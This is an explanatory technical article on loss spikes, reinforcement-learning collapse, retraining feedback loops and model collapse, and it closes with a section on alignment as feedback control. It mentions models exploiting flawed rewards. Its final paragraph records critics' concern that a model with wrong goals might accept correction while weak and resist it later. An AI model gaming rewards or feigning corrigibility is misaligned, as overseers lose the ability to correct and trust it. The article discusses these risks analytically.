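Weight decay, a small pull of all weights towards zero, gives the direction some curvature and resists the drift, much as leakage did in adaptive control. Chen and colleagues found that it delayed the failure. The ratio of the average logit's size to the spread between logits is a better warning than sharpness, because the relative rounding error rose with this ratio in their BF16 runs.

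### Spikes in the K2-Horizon runs

*K2-Horizon* contains an unusually complete record of spikes, including those in stretches of training that the engineers later discarded. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases. The report defines a spike as a rise in the loss to more than five times its typical fluctuation above its recent median.

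| Model | Updates | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Spikes in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

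Most of the largest model's loss spikes were short. Half of those that remained in phase 1 lasted four updates or fewer. But in one spike, on a discarded stretch of training, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 updates.

Spikes continued well past the early part of training in every run except that of the 0.9B model, the only one whose step size decreased during this stage. The developers suggest that holding the step size at its peak caused the late spikes in the others. An earlier model from the same group, trained with a decreasing step size, also had most of its spikes early. But the runs also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

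Results were mixed in the next stage of training, which mostly used lower step sizes. Spikes on the 375B model were much smaller and rollbacks were shallower. But there were 3 rollbacks in 57,000 updates, a slightly higher rate than in phase 2, which had 11.

The gradient norm, the overall length of the gradient, was a poor early warning of spikes. When its logarithm was one standard deviation higher than usual over the previous ten updates, the odds of a spike rose by a factor of 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2. Increases between 11 and 100 updates earlier had no measurable link to spikes. The developers note that the late rise may be the beginning of the spike itself. A warning of ten updates or fewer leaves almost no time to act, since their system saved a checkpoint only about every 250 updates and checked the loss every 30 minutes.

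The system automatically returned to a recent checkpoint when the loss stayed too high for ten updates in a row. This failed repeatedly after the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18 near update 199,555 and the system resumed from update 199,500. Of the ten attempts from there, six reached update 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few updates. The engineers then went back to update 196,000, and the new run passed the same point without a spike. Four later restarts from update 199,500 also passed it.

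More spikes occurred later in the run. The system restarted from update 200,500 more than forty times, and training got past this point only after a rollback to update 200,000. The developers set no limit on automatic restarts because an engineer can infer from repeated failures at one point that the checkpoint itself may be the problem.

### Whether data or the state of the network causes spikes

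PaLM's engineers skipped data because a particular batch seemed to set off each spike. Skipping stopped the spikes, but this is weak evidence that the data were at fault, because restarting from an earlier checkpoint and training on other batches also changes the parameters and the optimizer's running averages. The engineers got better evidence by replaying the same batches from other checkpoints. No spikes occurred, so the batches alone were not enough to cause them.

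The failures near update 199,500 suggest that both the data and the network's state matter. The spikes began within a narrow range of updates, which suggests that particular batches triggered them if each restart used the same sequence of data, as appears to be the case. But the run passed that range after restarting from an earlier checkpoint, so the same batches were harmful only to a network in a certain state. Going back 3,500 updates could produce a different state even with the same data if training was chaotic or rounding differed slightly.

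Among the smaller K2-Horizon models, the 7B and 32B models saw the same batches in the same order, yet the 7B model had 509 spikes and the 32B model had 105. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their data, and had 226 and 33 spikes. Bad data alone cannot explain these differences. But the 7B and 32B models differed in both size and step size, and the 3.7B and 36B models in both size and architecture, so the comparisons do not identify which property made some models more vulnerable.

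Chen and colleagues tested the question directly on short-lived spikes in small models. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes but slowed learning. Skipping whole batches with extreme losses and restoring Adam's earlier averages only postponed the spikes. Changing the network worked better. The spiking models had normalisation layers, which keep signals at a standard size, but these layers had no learned scaling factors. Adding those factors, with the data and all other settings unchanged, eliminated the spikes in all five pairs of runs.

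Data can therefore determine when a spike occurs, but whether an ordinary batch can cause one depends largely on the network's state and design. Skipping a batch may be enough if the network is only temporarily vulnerable. If it stays vulnerable, as DeepSeek-V4 and the small models with unscaled normalisation did, another batch will probably trigger the next spike.

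## Collapse in reinforcement learning of language models

After pretraining on fixed text, developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning. The model generates answers to prompts, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then generates the next batch, so a bad update also worsens the data from which the model would have to recover, which doesn't happen with the fixed text of pretraining. Researchers call it collapse when a run loses most of its reward in this way, often over a short stretch of training.

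The policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with y, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The policy gradient method changes the parameters by

θ ← θ + η × average of A∇log π(y|x)

over the sampled answers. The advantage A is an answer's reward minus a baseline. GRPO, a widely used method, samples several answers to each prompt and takes their mean reward as the baseline. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25. The update then raises the probability of every token in the two good answers and lowers it in the other six.

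Generating answers is slow, so many systems make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that generated the data. PPO, which GRPO builds on, therefore uses the probability ratio r, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. It maximises the smaller of rA and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where A is the token's advantage. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is 20% more likely than before, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it is 20% less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to move further, but it does not pull the policy back or stop small movements from adding up over many batches.

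### How a small bias feeds on itself

Ordinary training on example answers is a special case of the policy gradient, in which good answers have an advantage of 1, bad ones have 0, and the data never change. It is stable even when a different model wrote the examples. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) investigated why reinforcement learning is so much more sensitive. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, and slightly perturbed the weights of the copy that generated the answers. Advantages of 1 and 0 were the only stable choice of the three they tried when that copy stayed fixed, but the least stable when they refreshed it from the trained model after every update.

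A model with only two possible tokens shows why. Suppose that both tokens always earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn, and that the update uses the reward without a baseline. Let p be the first token's probability in the copy that computes gradients, z its log-odds there, and q its probability in the copy that generates. The average update is

z ← z + η(q − p)

which is zero if the copies agree. Now let the generating copy start with log-odds 0.1 higher, with p = 0.5 and η = 1. If the generating copy stays fixed, p rises to 0.525 and stops. If each refresh restores the gap of 0.1, p keeps chasing q. It reaches 0.86 after 100 updates and 0.99 after 1,000, so the model has all but lost one of its two options although the rewards never favoured either.

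Marek and Ryabinin call this part of the update drift. Subtracting the mean reward would remove it here, but not in a real model. The expected advantage is positive partway through a promising answer and negative after a mistake, so drift remains at the points the model should learn from. Their remedy, score centering, cancels the drift exactly by subtracting the average of ∇log π under the generating copy at each token.

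### A controller for the distance from a reference model

Many systems also penalise movement away from a reference model, usually the one with which training started. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 against a reward model, a network that predicts which of several texts people will prefer. Its predictions are less reliable for text unlike its training examples, so they used the reward

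R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score and ρ is the reference model. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the two distributions differ, in units called nats. Without the penalty, the model produced gibberish.

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. For some tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β during training to hold a target distance, 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment:

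e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

The limit on e means that β changes by at most 2% at a time, so it needs at least 35 adjustments to double.

They describe this as a proportional controller, because each change is proportional to the current error. But each update multiplies the previous β, so log β is in effect a running sum of past errors, which control engineers call integral control. Integral control removes any lasting error, but it tends to overshoot because the sum is still high when the error reaches zero.

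For example, suppose that the KL would settle at a value proportional to 1/β², as it does for normally distributed rewards, and that each update closes 5% of the remaining gap to that value. Near the target, the linearised loop has complex eigenvalues of magnitude 0.98. The KL swings around its target with a period of about 64 updates, and each swing is about 27% as large as the one before. The loop is stable, but the swings would last longer if the policy responded more slowly.

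### A multiplier that enforces a limit

In other tasks the designers want to limit a cost C, such as the number of collisions, to at most d. The standard method maximises the reward minus λC and adjusts the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(C − d))

This is integral control again, so the multiplier λ rises for as long as the cost is above its limit. λ therefore peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, and then pushes the cost well below it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel observed this pattern in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), with the cost and λ oscillating a quarter of a cycle apart. The oscillation is caused by the same rotation that affects two-player training.

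They damped it by adding a proportional term, which depends on the current violation instead of the accumulated one. Take the problem of minimising ½ax² subject to x = 1, with continuous updates. The integral rule with gain α gives

x″ + ax′ + α(x − 1) = 0

This is the equation of a damped spring, and a proportional term of strength k increases the damping from a to a + k. If x starts from rest at 0, with a = 0.2 and α = 1, it overshoots the constraint by 73% of the initial distance. Adding a proportional term with k = 1 reduces the overshoot to 9%.

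Stooke and colleagues also added a derivative term, which responds to the latest rise in cost and can act before the cost reaches its limit. They tested the rules with PPO in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals without touching hazards. With the integral rule alone, the cost oscillated or overshot in most environments. In four environments, with four runs per setting, adding the proportional term reduced total violations at every integral gain below 0.1. Raising the integral gain to 0.1 also removed the oscillations, but it made the penalty swing between extremes and the robots earned less reward. The derivative term removed overshoot that remained with the other two terms.

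Like the MIT rule, these controllers are sensitive to scale. Multiplying all rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing the controller's gains by 10. Rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient made learning nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales. None of these experiments involved a language model.

### Two engines with the same weights

Large systems generate answers with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. The inference engine therefore samples from a policy μ that differs slightly from the training engine's π. This difference, called the training-inference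 mismatch, provides the kind of persistent bias required in the two-token example.

The errors compound because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the two engines' probabilities for each token differ by one rounding step at 1. That step is about 0.78% in BF16 and 0.098% in FP16, an older 16-bit format with more digits of precision. The table shows the ratio between the two engines' probabilities for a 1,000-token answer.

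| Error per token | All errors in the same direction | Random directions, typical size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78% (BF16) | 2,400 | 1.28 |
| 0.098% (FP16) | 2.65 | 1.03 |

Most real errors are smaller than this and partly cancel, but a few are far larger. If the log-probabilities differ by 1 on a single token, the ratio changes by a factor of 2.7.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) treats the usual token-by-token objective as a first-order approximation to the expected reward of a whole answer. This approximation replaces a product of ratios with 1 plus the sum of the individual errors. If all the errors are in the same direction, the approximation gives 1.98 in FP16, where the exact product is 2.65, but only 8.8 in BF16, where the exact product is 2,400.

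The standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each answer by the ratio π/μ. The weighted gradient is correct on average, but a few answers with very large ratios can dominate it. Most systems therefore cap the weights or discard extreme samples, which brings back some of the bias.

### Training without the mismatch

Collapse has many possible causes, and until May 2026 nobody could say how much of it was due to the mismatch between training and inference engines. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) then introduced VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. VeXact shares the training engine's model code and always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. The researchers ran the same training with VeXact and with vLLM, a standard inference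 engine.

Their first test used a plain policy gradient with one update per batch, so that clipping and reuse of old data could not affect the result. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. With vLLM, performance improved until about update 280. The training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and the AIME score to 0.534.

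The second test used GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B with several updates per batch. VeXact kept the reward near 0.93. With vLLM, the outcome depended on which engine supplied the old probability in the ratio r. When the training engine recomputed it, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 updates, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after update 1,665. When the inference engine supplied it, the reward fell to about 0.4 but stayed above zero. VeXact was also more stable with two other random seeds, another dataset and a small Llama model.

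Recomputing the probability fails because it leaves out the policy that generated the data. Using the inference engine's probability corrects this, but the gradient still improves the training engine's probabilities, and that improvement may not carry over to the inference engine. In the first ten updates of a run on school mathematics problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

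In the recomputed runs, a standard monitor, the estimated KL between the current and old policies, did not reveal the start of the failure. It stayed close to its VeXact value for the first 700 updates, while the reward was already falling. The best correction the researchers tried capped the weights of individual tokens and discarded answers whose total mismatch was too large. Its results came close to VeXact's, but the researchers needed VeXact for comparison to establish this.

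This is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can cause collapse, at least on mathematics problems and at these model sizes. However, the mismatch does not always cause collapse. Marek and Ryabinin trained the base version of the same 30-billion-parameter model with mildly quantised generation, in which the inference engine stored numbers at reduced precision, and the uncorrected policy gradient stayed stable for 800 updates. At stronger quantisation, the uncorrected policy gradient became unstable, and score centering began to outperform capped importance weights.

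### The FP16 remedy

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, had already proposed a much simpler fix. They ran both engines in FP16, which uses three more bits for precision than BF16 but can only represent numbers up to about 66,000, compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ for BF16. BF16's wider range matters in pretraining, but the sizes of the weights and signals are largely settled by the time reinforcement learning starts. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

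For their main test, Qi and colleagues chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, already solved on 20% to 80% of attempts. A sound algorithm should raise training accuracy on these problems to nearly 100%. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Capping the importance weights of individual tokens raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but only delayed the collapse. Discarding whole answers with large importance weights kept training stable and reached 95%. In FP16, the plain policy gradient with uncapped importance weights reached 99%, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared.

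FP16 also stabilised or improved training on a 14-billion-parameter model, the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and a Llama-based model whose BF16 run had destabilised after about 150 updates. Training in BF16 while generating in 32-bit precision also worked, but made generation nearly three times slower. Qi and colleagues conclude that precision is the root cause of the mismatch, which is true of mismatch due to rounding. FP16 does not fix the mismatch that arises when answers come from outdated weights, and many developers want to generate in 8-bit formats because they use fewer computing resources.

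### Which policy should improve

Users receive answers from the inference engine, yet the gradient improves π. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that training should aim to improve μ instead. Writing J for a policy's average reward, they split the change in μ's reward into three parts:

J(μ_new) − J(μ_old) = [J(μ_new) − J(π_new)] + [J(π_new) − J(π_old)] + [J(π_old) − J(μ_old)]

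Suppose an update raises π's accuracy from 60% to 63% but lowers μ's from 59% to 58%. The three parts are then −5, 3 and 1 percentage points, which sum to −1. Accuracy rises by 3 points in the training engine but falls by 1 point for users.

Liang and colleagues' method makes an update with capped importance weights, copies the new weights to the inference engine and generates answers to validation problems. If the training engine assigns much higher probability to the good answers than the inference engine does, the system undoes the update. They tested this with 8-bit generation, which makes the mismatch between the engines large. On Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 66.7%, against 64.4% for GRPO and 65.7% for a version that lowered the step size. On Qwen3-1.7B the three figures were 54.0%, 50.9% and 52.2%. These gains are modest, but theirs was the only method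 of those tested that did not deteriorate sharply as training continued.

A control experiment supports their explanation over the alternative that undoing updates stabilises a run just by slowing it down. Undoing 67% of updates at random did not prevent collapse, whereas the selective checks kept the run stable while undoing 53.5%. When added to ordinary GRPO without the capped weights, the checks prevented collapse but gave an average of only 62.8%, so they could not replace a good update. They also rest on a noisy estimate and do not guarantee that μ improves.

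### Telling the causes apart

The cause of a collapse is rarely clear from the logs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, list faults from large training runs on Huawei's Ascend processors, including failed weight copying, rounding differences, inconsistent expert routing and badly chosen penalties. They warn that different faults can produce similar symptoms. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that change one factor at a time.

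#### Stale data

Many systems generate answers while training continues to keep processors busy, so the answers come from older weights. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated this lag from numerical error by computing a third probability with the training engine and the old weights. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 updates, either with 8-bit generation from the current weights or with precise generation from the initial weights throughout. The table gives final accuracy.

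| Correction | 8-bit generation | Stale weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Capped importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped weights and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Without either problem, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%. Score centering thus repaired all the damage from 8-bit generation but little of the damage from stale data. Li and colleagues explain that the numerical error stayed roughly constant, whereas the lag grew with every update, and the bias it caused made the next update worse. Copying the latest model weights to the inference engine breaks this loop. On Qwen3-1.7B, doing so whenever the importance weights became too uneven prevented collapses that clipping alone did not prevent.

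Going 40 updates without refreshing the weights is a severe test, and the result for PPO depends on details of the setup. PPO did train with stale data in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, which Li and colleagues attribute to a different choice of old policy in the ratio. Li and colleagues found that the numerical error stayed constant, whereas Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow before every collapse. These findings may be compatible, because Li and colleagues deliberately kept their runs short enough to avoid collapse, and the growth may start later. The growth could be a result of the collapse as well as a cause.

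#### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny numerical difference can make the two engines send a token to different experts, which changes the output far more than rounding does. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the engines' log-odds for the same tokens. The differences were small and bounded in a model without experts, but a mixture-of-experts model also had rare, very large ones, which became more extreme when the engines' routing differed at more layers. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies routing as the main source of instability in such models. It reuses the inference engine's choice of experts during training, which reduced the mismatch and stabilised the runs. Routing makes the problem worse, but a model without experts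 can also collapse, as Qwen3-1.7B did with vLLM.

#### Loss of diversity

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time has little to learn from, because all the advantages are close to zero. The evidence that low diversity causes collapse is weaker. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at sampling temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, where higher temperatures produce more varied output. Training was better and more stable at higher temperatures, but they only delayed the collapse. The mismatch also varied with temperature, so it is unclear from this experiment whether diversity or the mismatch mattered. The mismatch can also reduce diversity, as in the two-token example.

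Liu and colleagues had more success when they penalised the mismatch itself, using a multiplier like the one that limits a robot's cost. Penalising every difference between the engines prevented collapse but slowed learning, while penalising only those above a threshold kept the run stable and gave better results.

#### Faulty rewards

Rewards cannot explain the difference between VeXact and vLLM, because both runs scored answers the same way. The measured reward also falls when the mismatch ruins a run, whereas it rises when a model exploits a flawed reward, even as the answers get worse. Distance from the reference model can help detect such exploitation. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, a 2024 paper on controlling writing style, discarded runs that ended more than 20 nats from the reference model, because large distances tended to accompany repetitive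 text that exploited the reward.

But a model can learn the wrong behaviour without collapsing, even if it stays close to the reference. Ziegler and colleagues once introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the penalty still favoured natural language. Because people had given sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else, in fluent English, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

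## Whether repeated retraining and correction settle

Developers usually deploy a model, collect new data and train a successor, often to correct faults in the last version. Each round turns one model into the next, just as a gradient step turns one set of parameters into the next. The sequence of models can therefore settle, oscillate or diverge, even if every training run within it converges.

### Predictions that change their own data

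A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative because they influence the outcome they predict.

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining finds the parameters θₜ₊₁ that minimise the average loss on D(θₜ). A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

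ε < γ/β

These constants are unrelated to earlier uses of the same letters. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data change with the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance of 1 apart, turning one model's data into the other's requires moving the data points by at most ε on average. The constant γ is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction, for any data point, and must be positive. Moving the parameters or a data point by a distance of 1 changes the gradient by at most β.

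In the proof, changing the parameters by 1 moves the data by at most ε, which changes the average gradient by at most εβ. The slope of the loss changes by at least γ per unit of distance, so the minimum moves by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that after t rounds, the distance to the stable model is therefore at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the starting distance.

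The simplest case is a forecast θ of a single number z, with loss ½(z − θ)², which makes γ and β both 1. Suppose the average outcome is μ + εθ, where ε can now be negative and its absolute value is the sensitivity. Retraining gives

θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ

The stable forecast is μ/(1 − ε). Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from this value by ε, as each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ.

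For example, when the forecast journey time on a road is high, some drivers go elsewhere, so ε is negative. With μ = 45 minutes and ε = −0.5, the stable forecast is 30 minutes, and a forecast of 31 is followed by 29.5, 30.25 and 29.9. With μ = 66 and ε = −1.2, the stable forecast is again 30, but a forecast of 31 is followed by 28.8, 31.4 and 28.3, and after ten rounds the forecast is 36.2. On a real road the swings would eventually stop growing, because a forecast can divert only a limited number of drivers.

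Smaller corrections make this oscillation die out. If each round moves the forecast only halfway to its retrained value, 31 is followed by 29.9 and 30.01. In general, moving a fraction η of the way gives a multiplier of 1 − η(1 − ε), so the forecasts settle for any ε below 1 if η is small enough. If ε is above 1, changing the forecast shifts the outcome in the same direction by a larger amount, and the multiplier exceeds 1 at every positive η.

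The condition ε < γ/β cannot be loosened in general, since Perdomo and colleagues found problems on which retraining fails to settle for any larger ε. Without positive curvature, retraining can fail even when the data depend only weakly on the model. For example, if the loss is zθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome z is εθ, retraining makes θ jump between 1 and −1 for every positive ε.

Retraining can settle on individual problems under weaker conditions than the general guarantees require. Perdomo and colleagues simulated 18,357 loan applicants who changed three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get better scores. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly and did not converge when they responded strongly. Taking a single gradient step per round also converged when responses were weak, although none of the tested settings met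 the condition that guarantees convergence.

### Stable models that are not the best

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, but another model might have a lower loss on the data that it produces itself. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on a feature X, equal to 1 or −1, and on the prediction itself. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so the stable point is μ/(1 − ε), but the loss is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) when each model is measured on the data it produces.

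With μ = ε = 0.2, the stable value is 0.25. When X is 1, this model predicts heads with probability 75%, which is correct. The value with the lowest average squared error is 0.33, which predicts 83% when the true probability is 77%. That model is overconfident, but its error is 0.183 instead of 0.188 because it makes the coin more predictable. If heads meant defaulting on a loan, the model would reduce its error partly by pushing risky borrowers further towards default. Neither stability nor low error therefore shows that a model influences people in a way its designers want.

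Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model, one that retraining leaves unchanged, is close to the best model if the data change only slightly when the model changes and the loss is strongly curved and not too sensitive to the data.

### Retraining on all past data

Some problems have no stable model. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Outcomes can jump like this when people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence of such a jump in Wisconsin schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff can receive extra help.

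A stable model can be hard to find even when one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a problem with no known efficient general method.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by keeping the old data and the old models. In the example with the jump, a forecast equal to the average of all past outcomes starts at 0 and goes to 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43. It approaches ½, which has the lowest loss. Each new outcome is a smaller share of the average, so the corrections shrink.

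Farina and Perdomo proved a general version for losses with positive curvature and bounded gradients. Developers retrain on all past data for T rounds and then choose one of the T models at random each time they need a prediction. On the data that this mixture produces, no single model can beat it by more than a margin that shrinks roughly as (log T)/T. The result holds regardless of how the data respond to the models. This kind of stability is weaker because it applies to the average over many models. A stable mixture also need not be the best one.

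### Training on a model's own output

A generative model can affect later training data more directly, because its output may become part of that data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied sequences of models, each trained on data generated by the one before. They call the resulting degradation model collapse. In early collapse, the models lose rare cases, and by late collapse the distribution they produce has little variety and little resemblance to the original.

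Limited samples are enough to cause collapse. If 1% of the original texts are about a rare topic, a random sample of 100 texts omits the topic 37% of the time. A model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in a sample without the topic will never write about it. Each topic's expected share in the next round equals its current share, so nothing corrects a share after chance has moved it, much as nothing corrects drift along the flat directions of a loss. Eventually only one topic is left. Limited model capacity and imperfect training can add errors.

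Shumailov and colleagues also proved that collapse occurs if each round fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous round's distribution. The variance goes to zero with probability 1, although its expected value never changes. With 100 samples per round, the typical variance halves about every 69 rounds. The expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit because a few runs end up very far from it. Minibatch training at large step sizes showed the same difference between the typical run and the average over runs.

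In their main language experiment, they fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on the previous one's output. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 34 after training on the real data. It rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations trained without any original data, but there was only minor degradation when a random 10% of the original data was kept. The runs that kept original data also used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original data.

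### What changes if the original data stay

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) makes a cleaner comparison between replacing earlier data with synthetic data each round and adding the synthetic data to it. For linear regression, the paper derives the expected squared error exactly. If each round replaces the data, its noise adds fully to the earlier errors, so the expected squared error after n rounds is n times the first model's. If the data accumulate, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the total when they first enter training. Their noise therefore adds only 1/i² of the first model's squared error, and the total never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64 times the first model's error.

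The table gives the error relative to the first model. In the middle column, each round discards the old data but generates a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would be.

| Round | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Keep all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A larger dataset slows the growth of the error, but the error stays bounded only if the old data is kept. Even then, later rounds add less and less error without repairing the earlier errors, as in retraining on all past outcomes.

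Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, which they trained on simple children's stories, starting each generation from scratch. When they replaced the stories with the previous model's output, predictions of real test stories got steadily worse, even when the synthetic dataset grew. When they added the output to the earlier stories instead, predictions stayed as good or improved. Accumulating data helped less with image models trained on faces. Their error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and they stopped generating details such as glasses.

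*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can avoid collapse and still leave the final model worse than one trained purely on real data.

King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) describes a proof about exponential families, a class of statistical models that includes the normal distribution. Standard training on a model's own output always leads to collapse in this class, but adding a single data point from outside prevents it, even if there is infinitely more synthetic data. The researchers found similar behaviour in one type of simple neural network but have not yet tested larger ones.

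A toy model shows how one real data point can keep an estimate from drifting without limit but still leave it inaccurate. Suppose each round estimates the mean of a normal distribution with a known spread from 100 synthetic values and the same single real value. The real value pulls the estimate about 1% closer to itself each round, so the multiplier is 0.99 instead of 1 and the drift is limited. But the estimate still fluctuates around the real value, typically by 0.7 standard deviations, and that value may be far from the true mean.

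### Alignment as a feedback-control problem

AI models increasingly help to build their successors, for example by writing training code or grading answers. A small departure from the intended behaviour could then grow from one model to the next. If it grew by 10% with each new model, it would be 117 times as large after 50 models. If the first model's departure were one-tenth as large, it would take only about 24 more models to reach the same size.

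Some alignment researchers conclude that developers should not rely on getting the first model exactly right. They compare the problem to sending a spacecraft to Mars. No launch angle is accurate enough to get it there unsteered, so engineers measure its deviations and correct them on the way. If each round of retraining multiplies a model's deviation from intended behaviour by 1.1, removing 30% of the deviation in each round would lower the multiplier to 0.77, so the deviation would shrink instead of growing.

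Repeated correction doesn't require a complete theory of how models change. A thermostat holds a room at the right temperature without a model of how the air moves, as long as the heater makes the room warmer. Simple controllers can steer systems much more complex than themselves, which matters if people and weaker models have to oversee stronger ones. Correction also gets easier near the target, where a system usually responds predictably to small changes. Unlike the operators of a spacecraft in flight, developers can stop after each round, test the model and continue only once they have corrected it.

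The proposal requires tests that detect every important kind of deviation, and corrections that can reverse each kind faster than it grows. The tests could include trying to provoke bad behaviour and inspecting the network's internal workings, and the corrections could include further training. The first model would also have to be close enough to the target that it does not resist correction.

Critics reply that no reliable measure of the error exists. Navigators know where Mars is, but people cannot fully specify how an advanced AI system should behave, and their views may change as they learn more. They also argue that developers with such a measure could train the model on it and would hardly need control theory. This second point is weaker, because a test may be too slow or expensive to run at every update but still be useful between training rounds.

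Measurement errors also limit how well a controller can correct deviations. If a test misses the first 2 units of a deviation, feedback can bring the test result to zero and leave the model 2 units off target. Feedback does not correct deviations in directions that no test covers. Training against a flawed test may also improve the score without improving the behaviour. The sensor offset in Rohrs's example had a worse effect, because it kept increasing the gain until the controller became unstable.

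Another objection is that the changes may be abrupt. A new ability could appear within a single round, so corrections that worked on one model could fail on the next. Some critics think a model could have the wrong goals from the start but accept correction while it is too weak to resist. The measured error would then stay small, instead of growing gradually, until corrections stopped working.

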